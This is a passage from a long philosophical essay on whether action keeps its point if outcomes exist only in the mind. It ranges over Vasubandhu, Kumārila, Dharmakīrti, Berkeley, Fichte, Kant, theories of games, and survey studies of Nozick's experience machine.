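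The account also explains why a sleeper's state of mind matters. If a deed is mainly an intention, a weak intention makes a weak deed. Vasubandhu's critics in the Mīmāṃsā school, which defends the authority of the Vedas, also thought the dreaming mind was weak. According to Keith's *Karma Mimansa*, they used this weakness to explain why dreams are deceptive. They supported the claim of weakness by arguing that the mind seems entirely absent in deep sleep, so it is perhaps only half present in dreams.

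Vasubandhu's appeal to sleep seems to conflict with his reply to an objection one verse earlier. The opponent objects that if waking life were like a dream, people would notice. Vasubandhu replies that nobody knows a dream is a dream until she wakes up, and that ordinary people are all still asleep because they have a long habit of believing in external objects. If sleep makes a dreamed murder less serious, why doesn't this longer sleep make every murder less serious? Perhaps he would say that drowsiness, unlike false belief, weakens the mind. Othello's intention to kill Desdemona, for example, was strong even though he was badly mistaken about her.

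### The butcher and the ram

A killing requires a death as well as an intention. In the commentary on verse 19, an objector asks how a ram can die when a butcher attacks it if neither has a body. The objector also asks how the butcher can be guilty of taking the ram's life if he doesn't cause its death.

Vasubandhu accepts that the butcher is guilty of killing only if the ram dies and the butcher causes its death, although he could have replied that the intention to kill was enough. He claims that an event in the butcher's mind acts directly on the ram's mind and ends the series of experiences that made up the ram's life. The death is therefore real, and it occurs in the ram's mind rather than the butcher's.

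To show that one mind can affect another like this, Vasubandhu mentions demons who make people lose their memories and a monk who used his powers to give someone a dream. He also cites the story of the Daṇḍaka forest, whose inhabitants all died because some sages were angry with them. An opponent might say that spirits friendly to the sages killed them. Vasubandhu replies that the Buddha used this story to prove that mental violence is worse than physical or verbal violence, and that the story wouldn't prove this if spirits had done the killing. This answer is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the Buddha's authority.

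The Stanford entry gives a more general argument. People usually think that when one person speaks to another, the speaker's mind moves her mouth, her mouth makes a sound, and the sound reaches the listener's ears and then his mind. This account requires the mental to cause the physical and the physical to cause the mental, and both steps are hard to explain. Vasubandhu's account has only one step, from the speaker's mind to the listener's. Kim argued that a physical cause makes a distinct mental cause redundant, and Vasubandhu in effect thinks the reverse.

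But Vasubandhu still has to distinguish attacking from wishing. A man can wish a ram dead without harming it, while a butcher can kill it with a knife. Vasubandhu can say that the experience of swinging a knife differs from the experience of wishing, and that only the first usually has this effect on the ram. He then needs something to explain why knife-experiences are regularly more dangerous than wishes. If nothing does, the realist's account seems better, because it can explain the difference by appealing to a real knife.

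Delayed effects are another difficulty for Vasubandhu. Anscombe's man at the pump poisons a household that may not drink until the next day, when he is thinking about something else. A realist can say that the poison was in the cistern all night. Vasubandhu denies that the cistern exists outside the mind, but he can appeal to traces of past deeds, which his school thought remained in a *storehouse consciousness* beneath ordinary awareness. He could say that the trace in the poisoner's mind affects the household when they seem to drink. The trace would then have to cause the harm that the realist attributes to the poison, and only to the people who seem to drink.

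### Kumārila and the cow

Kumārila, a Mīmāṃsā philosopher of the seventh century, attacked the Buddhist view in his *Ślokavārttika*. In *Between Vasubandhu and Kumarila*, Yadav and Allen freely reconstruct a debate between the two philosophers, who lived centuries apart. In their version, Kumārila argues that people act because they want things they don't yet have. If consciousness could create states of affairs at will, nobody would have to act to achieve their ends. Nobody would need to say "bring the cow", and a Buddhist who wished to be in nirvana would already be there.

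Yadav and Allen have Vasubandhu reply that people lack things because they desire them, not the other way around. This might persuade someone to desire less, but it doesn't explain why a person who wants milk goes to the cow and not to the well.

A more direct reply is that Vasubandhu never said consciousness could create things *at will*. The inmates of hell would get rid of the guardians immediately if they could, but their experiences follow from past deeds, not from their wishes. An appearance can be as hard to wish away as a physical object, so there may still be a reason to work for what one wants.

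Kumārila has a better objection, which concerns what people act to get. A thirsty traveller walks towards what looks like water. If it is a mirage, she has made a mistake and will be disappointed. She seems to want water, but on the Buddhist view there is no external water even when there is no mirage, so she can get only more experiences. Kumārila thinks that Buddhists therefore can't explain her mistake or her reason for walking.

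Kumārila also argues that illusions depend on real things. People can mistake a shell for silver only because they have come across both, and even dreams draw on past experience. This resembles Dretske's claim that an agent needs some real outcomes in its past. Vasubandhu's answer, in verse 17, is that remembering requires only an earlier appearance. Kumārila's examples show that dreams draw on earlier experience, but not that this experience first came from external objects.

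Kumārila also offers a way to tell waking from dreaming. As *Slokavartika a Study* summarises his argument, ordinary waking cognitions are true because no later cognition contradicts them, whereas waking up contradicts a dream. Vasubandhu would deny the premise, because he believes that enlightened people do later have a cognition that contradicts their waking ones, and see that there were never any external objects. Most people have had no such experience, so they would have to trust him about it.

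### Dharmakīrti's test

Dharmakīrti, one of the most important Buddhist logicians, made causal efficacy (the ability to have effects) the mark of what is ultimately real. Vasubandhu's opponent had demanded this efficacy of appearances, and Dharmakīrti made it part of a Buddhist definition of reality. A fire can burn wood, but the general idea of fire can't burn anything, so in his view the fire is real and the general idea is only a construct.

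The Sanskrit term he uses for causal efficacy, *arthakriyā*, can also mean the achievement of a purpose. This gives him an account of success and error in action. The traveller's cognition of water is reliable if acting on it gets her what people want from water. If she reaches the place and is still thirsty, she has seen a mirage. She doesn't first have to establish whether water exists outside her mind.

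The test seems to help with Kumārila's objection, since it explains why the traveller walks towards one appearance and not another. She expects to be able to drink when she gets there. But a dreamer may also drink and then dream that her thirst has gone. If this counts as success, the dream water passes the test. If it doesn't, because she will wake up thirsty, waking thirst has to count for more than dreamed thirst, and the test alone doesn't explain why.

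Dharmakīrti sometimes writes as if there were external objects and sometimes argues that there are none. If there are external objects, causal efficacy is a power of the water, but if there are none, it can only be a pattern in experience, in which one appearance leads to another. The traveller may not be able to tell which is true, since her thirst goes away in either case.

Dharmakīrti's test also applies to the woman reaching for the switch. Her thought of the lit room can have effects, but the room she imagines can't, so by his standard only the thought is real.

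### Berkeley's fire

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley also denied that matter exists outside the mind. Kellner and Taber contrast his method with Vasubandhu's. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley argues from the start that houses and mountains are collections of qualities such as colour and shape, and that these can exist only in a mind that perceives them.

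In Berkeley's view, ideas are completely inert, and only minds act, by willing. A person can call up the idea of a lit room whenever she likes, but when she opens her eyes in daylight, she can't choose what she will see. Berkeley infers that another mind, God's, produces what she sees.

Berkeley considers the objection that a real fire is very different from the idea of one, as anyone who puts a hand in a fire will find out. He agrees, but replies that the pain of a real burn also differs from an imagined pain, and nobody thinks the real pain exists outside a mind. What people call real fire is livelier and more orderly than an imagined fire, and other experiences regularly follow it. Berkeley says the fire a person sees is a sign that warns her of the pain she will feel if she goes closer, and is not, strictly speaking, the cause of that pain.

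So Berkeley would answer the fourth demand differently from Vasubandhu. He would say that waking food doesn't cause strength any more than dream food does, but that God makes strength follow waking meals and not dreamed ones. This gives a reason for the regularities that Vasubandhu had trouble explaining, but it requires God to act every time a meal nourishes someone.

It also changes what the butcher does. For Vasubandhu, the butcher's mind acts directly on the ram's. Berkeley thinks that when people affect one another, they can will only the movement of their own limbs, and God decides what anyone else will perceive as a result. This is close to Davidson's view of the woman at the switch, who moves her hand, except that Berkeley leaves the rest to God.

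## Whether acting keeps its point if outcomes are only represented

Someone who accepts Berkeley's view that matter does not exist still has a reason to keep her hand out of the fire, because touching it will hurt as reliably as ever. In *The Vocation of Man* (1800), Johann Gottlieb Fichte imagines a man who also gives up belief in matter but can no longer see any reason to act.

Fichte had lost his professorship at Jena the year before in a dispute over whether he was an atheist. According to *Ironically, I Am Free* (Mirzakhan, 2023), Fichte completed the book in Berlin in response to that dispute. He wrote it for general readers and asks each of them to become the "I" who narrates it.

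### A world of pictures

In Book I the narrator concludes that each state of nature follows strictly from the one before. If a grain of sand lay a few paces further inland, the wind that carried it must have been stronger, and the earlier weather must have been different. In that weather one of his ancestors might have died of cold before having children. The narrator is part of the same chain, so nature acts through him and he does nothing himself. He can't fault this conclusion, and it makes him miserable.

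In Book II a spirit visits the narrator around midnight and offers to free him from his fear. Mirzakhan illustrates the spirit's argument with a pear. When the narrator sees green and tastes something tart, he is directly aware only of a change in his own state. He supposes that a pear caused the change because a law of his own thinking makes him always supply a cause, so he has added the pear himself. If all of nature is like the pear, he need not fear being a link in its chain, because the chain exists only in his thought.

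The narrator then sees that the argument also applies to him. He is aware of particular thoughts and feelings but never of a thinker who has them, and he supplies the thinker just as he supplied the pear. Only "pictures" are left, with nothing depicted and nobody to look at them. He has lost not only matter but also the minds and acts of will that Berkeley kept. The spirit tells him he should have expected this, because he asked what he could know, and knowledge consists of representations. The argument has rid him of an error but can't give him the truth.

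In Book III a voice within the narrator tells him that he exists to act and not only to know. At first he thinks this gives him something real. His representation of a tree is supposed to copy something that already exists, whereas a purpose is a model for something that does not exist yet. His power to produce that thing is not itself a representation. Anscombe drew the same contrast in direction of fit with the shopper and the detective. But he finds he can doubt this power too. Some other power may be producing his urge to act, or he may only think he feels the urge. If he takes these doubts seriously, he concludes, "I cannot will to act", because anything he seemed to do would appear to him as "a mere delusive picture".

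### The argument and a gap in it

The narrator has two worries. One is that his action may itself be only a picture, in which case there is no action to have a point. The other, the pointlessness objection, is that his action may bring about only more pictures, which could be true even if he were certain that he was acting.

1. Acting has a point only if the agent can take it to bring about something beyond her own representations.
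2. If all outcomes are only represented, no action brings about anything beyond the agent's own representations.
3. So if all outcomes are only represented, acting has no point.

Suppose the woman in the dark room is convinced that all outcomes are only represented. She knows that if she flips the switch, she will have the experience of a lit room. But premise 1 implies that she would only be replacing one representation with another, and that she has no reason to flip it.

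The argument has a gap, because premise 1 is about what an agent can *take* her action to do, while premise 2 is about what it actually does. A woman who has never heard of idealism takes herself to be lighting a real room, so she meets the condition in premise 1 even if there is no real room.

We could close the gap by strengthening premise 1, so that acting has a point only if it brings about something beyond the agent's representations. This seems too strong, since the paralysed woman had a purpose even though she brought about nothing in the room.

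The other way is to add that the agent *believes* all outcomes are only represented. She then can't think her action brings about anything else, so it will seem pointless to her. This is closer to Fichte, whose narrator describes how his actions would appear to him. So the argument only has to claim that acting would *seem* pointless to the agent, not that it would be pointless whatever she thought. But it then counts only against believing that outcomes are only represented, not against this being true. People who had never considered the possibility would go on acting as they do now.

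### Believing in order to act

The narrator escapes the conclusion of Book II without finding a mistake in its argument. He reasons that he ought to act and that acting presupposes a power to act and a world to act in, so he decides to accept both. Fichte calls this *faith* and describes it as "a resolution of the will to admit the validity of knowledge".

Fichte then explains how particular beliefs about the world depend on action. In his words, "we know because we are called upon to act". The narrator's conscience tells him to treat other people as free and independent, whatever they may be in themselves, and he can't see how to do this while thinking of them as products of his own mind. Hunger similarly makes him believe that bread is real.

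The obvious objection is that needing a belief is not evidence that it is true. A widow may be able to keep laying the table for two only if she believes her husband is coming home, but that gives her no grounds for thinking he is. The narrator sees this danger and asks at one point whether he is about to deceive himself "knowingly and intentionally". Vater (2013), in *Erkenntnis and Interesse*, reports that Friedrich Schelling, Fichte's younger ally and rival, complained that faith had as little place in philosophy as in geometry. Vater thinks this complaint applies only to the theology near the end of the book, and that the narrator's first act of faith is a natural belief with arguable premises.

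Fichte's defence starts from the claim that every piece of knowledge rests on some further piece, so a person who won't believe anything without proof will never believe anything. He adds that people came to believe in the world because they want to produce or enjoy something real, not because of any proof, and that they defend the belief with some bitterness when a philosopher attacks it. So the narrator is deliberately adopting a belief he already had by instinct, rather than inventing a comforting new one.

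Hoeltzel gives a more formal version of the defence in *Non-Epistemic Justification and Practical Postulation in Fichte*. Hoeltzel finds that Fichte follows a pattern of argument that Kant had used.

1. Every rational being, simply by being rational, is committed to a certain ultimate end.
2. She can understand this end as attainable only if she accepts a certain claim about the world.
3. Nobody could ever have real evidence for or against this claim.
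4. So she has sufficient rational grounds for accepting it, although they are not evidence.

This pattern doesn't justify the widow, because not all rational beings are committed to laying the table for two, and there is plenty of evidence about whether her husband is dead.

It is less clear that it justifies the narrator. Step 3 seems to conflict with Book II, where he met an argument he couldn't answer. If that argument showed that nothing exists beyond representations, he would be believing in a world against the evidence. Fichte has to say that the argument showed only that *knowledge* can't reach beyond representations. The spirit supports this reading when it tells the narrator that he may have another way of reaching reality. But it also says that the material world he used to believe in has vanished, which is harder to fit with this reading.

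Step 1 will persuade only those who feel that there is something they must do. Fichte accepts this and says he won't press his conviction on others by reasoning. Mirzakhan compares the book to a sermon, which has to bring its readers to feel their freedom for themselves. But Fichte thinks hardly anyone can stand outside the argument. A man who says that other people are only pictures will soon protest if someone treats him as a lump of matter. His protest shows that he doesn't believe his own theory, but not that the theory is false.

 

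In Book II the narrator decided that he could perhaps say "it is thought" but not that he himself was thinking. Step 1 therefore assumes that there is a rational being who has ends, an assumption the narrator had given up in Book II. Fichte would answer that the narrator's resolution restores this being before anything else.

Step 2 is the weakest. Davidson's man presses hard as he writes to make ten carbon copies, even though he doesn't believe he is succeeding. Rescuers dig through rubble for days without knowing whether anyone underneath is alive. They only have to think that someone *might* be, and an agent who is undecided about the world beyond her representations can act in the same way. So the need to act may be a reason not to become convinced that outcomes are only represented, but it doesn't require faith that they are real. Fichte could reply that anyone who only half believes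 in other people will look after them half-heartedly, but the rescuers' persistence suggests otherwise.

### Outcomes in other minds

Premise 2 may be false even if there is no matter. "Only represented" can mean that an outcome exists only in the agent's own representations, or that it exists only in some mind. Suppose the woman turns on the light so that a guest can see the stairs. If the guest also has a mind, and now sees the stairs, she has caused something beyond her own representations, even if no lamp exists outside all minds. Vasubandhu's view that minds affect one another directly would allow for this.

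Fichte reaches a position of this kind. Hoeltzel notes that Fichte first argues in the book for a real world beyond human representations and then describes that world as immaterial and intellectual. According to Vater, Fichte comes to believe in an infinite will that unites and mediates between all finite wills. So through faith the narrator has other people to act on, but not the material world of Book I.

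This reply doesn't help an agent who thinks hers is the only mind. The narrator says that speculation had led him to regard even other people as products of his own mind, and someone convinced of this can't believe she is helping a guest. The reply therefore limits the objection to the belief that there are no other minds, rather than idealism in general.

Even a solitary agent can bring about some outcomes that are real, not merely represented. If she takes a tablet for a headache and the pain stops, she has what she wanted, whether or not the tablet exists outside her mind, because the end of a pain is itself a real event. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user whatever experiences she likes, tests whether people would settle for outcomes of this sort. The woman who wants to read her newspaper presumably would not, since she wants to find out what has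 happened in the world.

### A will that achieves nothing

Premise 1 assumes that the point of acting lies in what the action brings about. Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* seems to offer an alternative. Kant holds that a good will is good because of how it wills, not because of what it achieves. Even if it tried its hardest and accomplished nothing, he says, it would still shine like a jewel with its full worth in itself, and its usefulness would be like the jewel's setting. But he means a will that involves "the summoning of all means insofar as they are in our control", not "a mere wish".

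Suppose the woman hears her guest stumbling about near the stairs and runs to the switch, but the bulb is dead and he falls. For Kant, her will has the same worth as if the light had come on. It would not have that worth if she had stayed in bed and hoped he would be careful. The paralysed woman's will may have full worth too, since Kant asks people to use only the means in their control, and she may have none except trying.

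This doesn't yet show that acting would keep its point if outcomes were only represented. The woman runs to the switch to save her guest from a fall, not to have a good will. She can summon means only if she thinks something might be a means. If she knew the bulb was dead, she would shout or fetch a torch. If she were convinced that there was no guest and nobody who could be hurt, she would have nothing to summon means for. Kant describes a will that fails, not one that is certain it can do nothing else. His example counts against the strengthened version of premise 1, on which an action must really bring something about, but not against the version about what the agent can take her action to do.

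Fichte agrees with Kant that people should do their duty whatever comes of it. He compares a dutiful person to someone who draws a line at a right angle and so fixes the points it will pass through, without first choosing a point to aim at. But he thinks a rational being can act only with an end in view, so he thinks obedience to duty must accomplish something. Yet it often seems to accomplish nothing, since many good intentions fail and crimes sometimes do more for human progress than the efforts of virtuous people.

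Fichte concludes that the will takes effect in another, invisible world, where willing alone changes things and "no step is ever lost". In his view, a person who has failed all her life to do any good in the visible world has still done good in the invisible one, but she must keep trying in the visible world and believe each time that the next attempt will work.

The argument is again that obedience would be pointless if it had no effect, so it must have one. Anyone who doubted this kind of argument when Fichte used it to restore the visible world will doubt it here. Hoeltzel defends it in *Transcendental Idealism and Theistic Commitment in Fichte* on the ground that a person can have good reasons for assenting to claims that knowledge can't settle. Vater observes that it depends on Kant's assumption that purposive action aims at more than worldly consequences, and that a utilitarian can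 reject this assumption. The argument also faces a difficulty that Vasubandhu faced. The woman who ran to the switch wasn't trying to improve an invisible world, and improving one leaves her guest lying at the bottom of the stairs.

### Playing for the sake of the struggle

Games challenge premise 1 more directly. Bernard Suits defined playing a game as voluntarily attempting to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, illustrates the fuller definition with basketball. The players try to get a ball through a hoop, which Suits calls the *prelusory goal* because it can be described without mentioning the rules. Anyone could achieve it with a ladder when no game is on. The rules forbid such easy methods, and players accept these rules because they make the game possible. The *lusory goal* is to get the ball through the hoop within the rules.

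Nguyen distinguishes two reasons for playing. In *achievement play*, people want to win, for its own sake or for what winning brings, such as money. In *striving play*, they take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen and his wife took up racquetball for their health and enjoyment. He tries hard to win when they play, but he imagines turning down free lessons from a professional because winning too easily would spoil the games. That would be odd if he mainly wanted to win. He also describes "stupid games", such as Twister, which are fun only if people try to succeed but are most fun when they fail.

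A striving player's goal may have almost no value to her outside the game. Nguyen describes people at a board game who work hard to collect piles of green tokens, then scoop them all into a plastic bag when the game ends. He calls such goals *disposable ends*. If struggling for worthless tokens can have a point, perhaps an agent who thinks the world consists of pictures could treat all her ends as disposable.

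Fichte considered something like this and hated it. He believed humanity was working towards a just and peaceful world, and he denied that people had this goal merely to exercise their powers on something great. If they could never reach the goal, he thought, human life would be a show for the amusement of some malignant spirit.

Striving play doesn't always require a goal that anyone can reach. Nguyen mentions a tennis volley in which the players try to keep the ball going as long as possible before they inevitably fail. But they can always hope to return the next ball, so they can do better or worse.

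Suppose someone has sealed a basketball hoop with clear plastic, and the players, who don't know this, run, pass and shoot for an hour. A striving player may have had all the struggle she wanted, although she could never have scored, while an achievement player has got nothing. If the players then learn about the plastic, they can keep throwing the ball at it, but it is doubtful that they can keep trying to score. Ludwig might say that they could if they had some reason to try, as the man with the immovable stone did. Even so, they would have lost the game they were enjoying, because no shot would now be better than another.

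Nguyen's account helps explain why. He thinks striving players have to put their larger purpose out of mind and treat winning almost as a final end. Otherwise they would delay winning to prolong the struggle. A friend's ten-year-old son did this at Monopoly, giving his father money whenever his father was about to lose so that he could bankrupt him again. Camp, discussing Nguyen's view, describes a disposable end as a goal that is genuine and non-instrumental but temporary. A player can hardly pursue a goal so wholeheartedly if she is convinced she can't get any closer to it. So the games reply still needs a goal that *seems* at least partly reachable, though it need not actually be.

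A player's goal can lie within her own representations. Someone who works on a chess problem in her head can succeed or fail without a board. She does need some fixed constraint, since there would be no problem to solve if she could change the rules whenever she got stuck. Nguyen finds the same thing in rock climbing, where a movement is elegant because it solves a puzzle in how to climb the rock. But the constraint doesn't have to be physical. The narrator of Book II can't choose what he will see, so once he again believes that he acts at all, he could set himself difficult tasks in his world of pictures and enjoy them. Premise 1 is therefore false as a claim about all action.

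Striving play also resembles Fichte's resolution of the will, because the player deliberately takes on an attitude so that she can act. But the attitude is a desire that lasts only for an evening, and she doesn't have to believe that green tokens are valuable. Fichte's narrator has to adopt a belief about what exists and keep it for life, and games give no reason to think that people can do that at will.

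Unlike striving play, much of what people do is for the sake of the outcome. A father who cooks dinner for his daughter wants her to be fed. If he had taken up this goal only to enjoy the challenge of cooking, he would not care afterward whether she had eaten. If he became convinced that she existed only in his mind, he could go on cooking and might still enjoy doing it well, but he could no longer do it for her.

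## Wanting an outcome and wanting it to seem so

A bus has gone off a mountain road, and a father knows that his daughter planned to be on it. He wants her to be safe. An official phones and wrongly tells him that she missed the bus. He weeps with relief while she lies injured in a ravine.

A desire that *p*, where *p* stands for any state of affairs, is satisfied if and only if *p*. The father wanted his daughter to be safe and she isn't, so his desire is unsatisfied, whatever he believes. But he *feels* satisfied, as people generally do when they believe they have what they want. Conversely, if she had missed the bus and the official had told him she was on it, he would have spent the night in anguish even though his desire was satisfied.

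He stops looking for his car keys as soon as he believes she is safe, and he would have stopped at the same moment if the news had been true. This behaviour would also fit a desire only for reassurance. But suppose that before the call someone had offered him a tablet that would convince him she was safe. If he had wanted only to believe it, he should have taken the tablet, which is quicker than driving into the mountains. He would almost certainly have refused, because then he would not have gone to help her.

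The father may also want to stop worrying. Because that desire concerns only his own state of mind, the false news satisfies it, but his desire about his daughter is still unsatisfied.

Whether the false news was *good* for him is a separate question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that, on mental state theories of well-being, only how a person's life feels from the inside matters in itself to how well it goes. The best known of these theories, *hedonism*, holds that only pleasure and pain matter in this way. Another holds that a person's life goes better when she *believes* she is getting what she wants. Someone who holds either theory can agree that the father's desire is unsatisfied but deny that this in itself makes his life worse.

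### Nozick's machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick posed a choice like the father's, but about a whole way of living. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as that of making a friend or writing a great novel. All the while you would be floating in a tank, and neuropsychologists would be producing the experience through electrodes on your head (quoted in Rowland 2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*). In a 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide machines for everyone, and users forget that they have plugged in. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and expected most people to refuse.

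Nozick's first reason for refusing to plug into the experience machine, according to Philosophy Now's *The Experience Machine and Psychiatric Drugs*, is that people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. He also thought that people want to be a certain kind of person and to have contact with something deeper than a man-made reality.

Nozick's main target was hedonism. His experience machine offers more pleasure than ordinary life, so if only pleasure were good for people, they ought to plug in. If they are right to refuse, something else must be good for them too.

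If Nozick is right, many desires have success conditions that no experience can meet. Some of these are desires to act, and even a real outcome wouldn't satisfy them unless the person brought it about. Suppose the machine's operators publish a great novel under the user's name while she floats in the tank. The novel exists, but she didn't write it, just as the woman in the dark room didn't turn on the light if a prowler turned it on first. Nozick assumes that the user does nothing in the machine, although one could argue that deeds in a virtual world are real deeds of some kind.

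Even if Nozick's claim about what people want is true, it would not follow that acting requires a real outcome. A person can want something real, act to get it and fail. The father would still have acted if he had driven to the wrong ravine.

### Asking people to choose

In a 2012 survey reported in Weijers (2014), *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) refused the 1974 version of the machine, as Nozick predicted. Users of that version come out every two years, and about 9% of those who refused said they did so because this would be depressing, a reason Nozick can't have intended.

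Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in 2010. He asked three groups of 24 students to imagine a visitor who tells them that their whole life so far has been a computer program and offers to unplug them. One group was told that they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, and 87% chose to stay in the machine. Another group was told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 50% stayed. The third group was told nothing about their real lives. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that only 13% chose reality in De Brigard's reversed scenario, but that figure comes from the version in which reality was a prison.

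De Brigard explains his results by *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. On this explanation, people refuse Nozick's machine because they think they are in reality now, and they stay in De Brigard's because he has told them they are already in a machine. But half of his students turned down a life of luxury in Monaco, which is equally hard to explain whether people care only about pleasure or only about reality. Rowland points out that De Brigard only made the machine the status quo, which doesn't remove the bias.

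Weijers tried to remove it with a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked participants what would be "the best thing for Boris to do for himself", ignoring the effects on anyone else, and about 55% chose the machine. Rowland reports 82 participants, but the figure in Weijers's own notes is 77, which fits the percentage better.

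An earlier run of the survey bears on Nozick's first reason. In 2011 Weijers told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 75 of 124 (60%) chose it for Boris. In the later version he wrote that people only *felt* as if they made such decisions, and that they didn't really do these things. Support for the machine fell by about six percentage points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. It should have fallen sharply if people cared a great deal about acting, so this is some evidence against Nozick, though students may not have noticed one changed sentence in a long story.

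Rowland objects that Boris's choice is not a fair test, because the machine offers him much more pleasure. People who chose the machine might value reality too, but value pleasure more. That would explain why more of De Brigard's students left the machine for Monaco than for prison. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three of them chose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

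Rowland did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia describes as a serious mistake. But Rowland did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is the freebie problem (Weijers and Nicholls 2018, *Freebie Problem*). If Boris loses nothing by living the real life, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it for him. Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, but the weight could be tiny.

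### The familiar, the machine and other people

In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, 29% of participants accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. The pill changes only how people feel, and leaves them perceiving the world as before. Someone who takes it can still write a novel or make a friend, so people who agree with Nozick about the value of doing things could accept the pill and refuse the machine. The gap need not mean that many people distrust tanks and electrodes and are used to pills.

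Weijers's students gave more direct evidence of distrust. About 34% of those who refused gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Another 10% seemed to have added something to the scenario, for example by calling the machine scary or unnatural, although Nozick himself thought its artificiality was a reason to refuse. If we discard these answers, about 37 refusals remain against 13 acceptances. Distrust therefore doesn't explain why most students refused, unless people's stated reasons are a poor guide to their real ones, which Weijers thinks possible.

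Philosophers don't seem to be much better at keeping to the rules. Some have argued that expert philosophers are immune to the biases that affect laypeople here, but Löhr (2018) reports evidence against this in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, such lapses of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers in Löhr's study who preferred reality, and 39% of the laypeople who did.

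In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of slides reviewing his earlier surveys, Weijers (2018) estimates why support for the machine rose by 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and Boris's. He attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant factors, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to making neither life the status quo. By this estimate, a preference for the familiar explains 12 of the 40 points, or up to 24 if choosing for a stranger also works by weakening that preference, as Weijers intended.

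The slides also report a new experiment about other people. Weijers asked 140 American adults to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine in 2062. Each machine serves one person, so they would meet only enhanced copies of the people they know. He asked them to ignore the effects on their families, and 42% accepted. He then asked another 101 people to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and were out of reach, and 68% accepted.

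This 26-point increase seems too large if people were really ignoring their families. Perhaps the first group felt they would be abandoning somebody. Weijers suggests instead that reality is worth less to people once those they love have left it. Basil Smith had similarly argued, about De Brigard's study, that holding on to people and places one values can be rational and need not be a bias. When Smith gave his own version to a more varied group in two countries, 71% chose to stay in the machine when leaving it meant starting life afresh.

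De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes refusals partly to status quo bias, and adds that people may be avoiding a risk. Both probably contribute. But neither would explain why acceptance rose from 42% to 68% once people's friends had gone, unless losing those friends had already ended the status quo they wanted to keep.

In the experiment closest to the father's case, which involves no machine, people chose on behalf of somebody whose beliefs differed from the truth (Arrieta Zefferino, *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*). Of these participants, 42% treated the other person's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29% gave weight to both. *Red or Blue Pill?* (Arrieta and Bolte, 2023), a registered plan for what appears to be the same study, explains that participants chose for someone called Alex, whose preference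 could be satisfied while his belief about it stayed fixed. If the father's case is like Alex's, most of these people would think that his daughter's real condition matters to how well his life is going, and about a fifth would think that only the telephone call does.

### From preferring reality to aiming at it

A hedonist can accept all these refusals and answer that people may prefer reality even if it isn't good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia notes that although most people want to be rich, someone who doesn't care about money isn't necessarily making a mistake.

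Nozick's defenders can answer that they are looking for the best explanation of people's preference for reality, not deducing reality's value from that preference. The best explanation of why so many people care about reality for its own sake may be that it is worth caring about. This answers the charge of bad logic, but status quo bias is only one of several other possible explanations. Evolution might also have produced creatures that care about reality whether or not it has any value in itself, since an animal content with seeming to eat would starve.

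The hedonist's reply does not answer the question about action. If the father prefers his daughter's safety to the belief that she is safe, he is aiming at her safety, even if the belief would be better for him.

Matthew Silverstein's reply does bear on action. He argues that the desire for pleasure shapes all other desires, so even people who refuse the machine are ultimately moved by pleasure. Even if he is right about where desires come from, and the father came to love his daughter partly because her company delighted him, the father still wants *her safety* and would refuse the tablet. To show that the father really wants a pleasant belief, Silverstein would need evidence of a hidden desire that outweighs the one the father acts on, and the refusals don't provide it.

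The surveys were designed to measure well-being, which limits their use as evidence about action. Weijers and Rowland told people to ignore the effects on everyone but Boris, because duties to others would distort a judgement about what is good for *him*. But one student in Weijers's survey refused the machine because of "responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in Löhr's wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." These people were breaking the rules of the thought experiment, but they were also describing an aim that no experience could satisfy, so their answers are among the best evidence the surveys produced about what agents aim at.

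Acceptances are harder to interpret. Someone who takes a dull job for the salary may have wanted to be a musician but wanted the money more. Similarly, a person who enters the machine may have wanted real friends and a real novel but given them up for something else she wanted. So even if everybody chose the machine, it wouldn't follow that people only want things to *seem* a certain way. Nor do refusals show that people always want something beyond their own experience, since someone who refuses may still take a tablet for a headache and want only to stop feeling it.

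The participants were also all answering questions about imaginary machines or other people's lives, and their answers shifted by tens of percentage points when the story changed. So the surveys are a poor guide to how many people would actually plug in. But they are strong evidence that some people want something beyond their own experience. The father might well enter a machine if his daughter had already entered one permanently, but until then he would want her to be safe.

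## Acting in dreams, games and virtual worlds

Nozick assumed that people in his experience machine would only seem to do things. Most people think the same of dreams, but they may be less sure about virtual worlds. Someone wearing a headset clearly decides to move her hand, but it isn't clear that a dreamer decides anything.

### Believing and choosing while asleep

Sosa (2005), in *Los sueños*, calls it the orthodox view that a dreamer's states of mind differ from waking ones only in their causes and effects. If this view is right, the dreaming woman really believes that she is in a dark room and really decides to flip the switch, so she is much like the paralysed woman.

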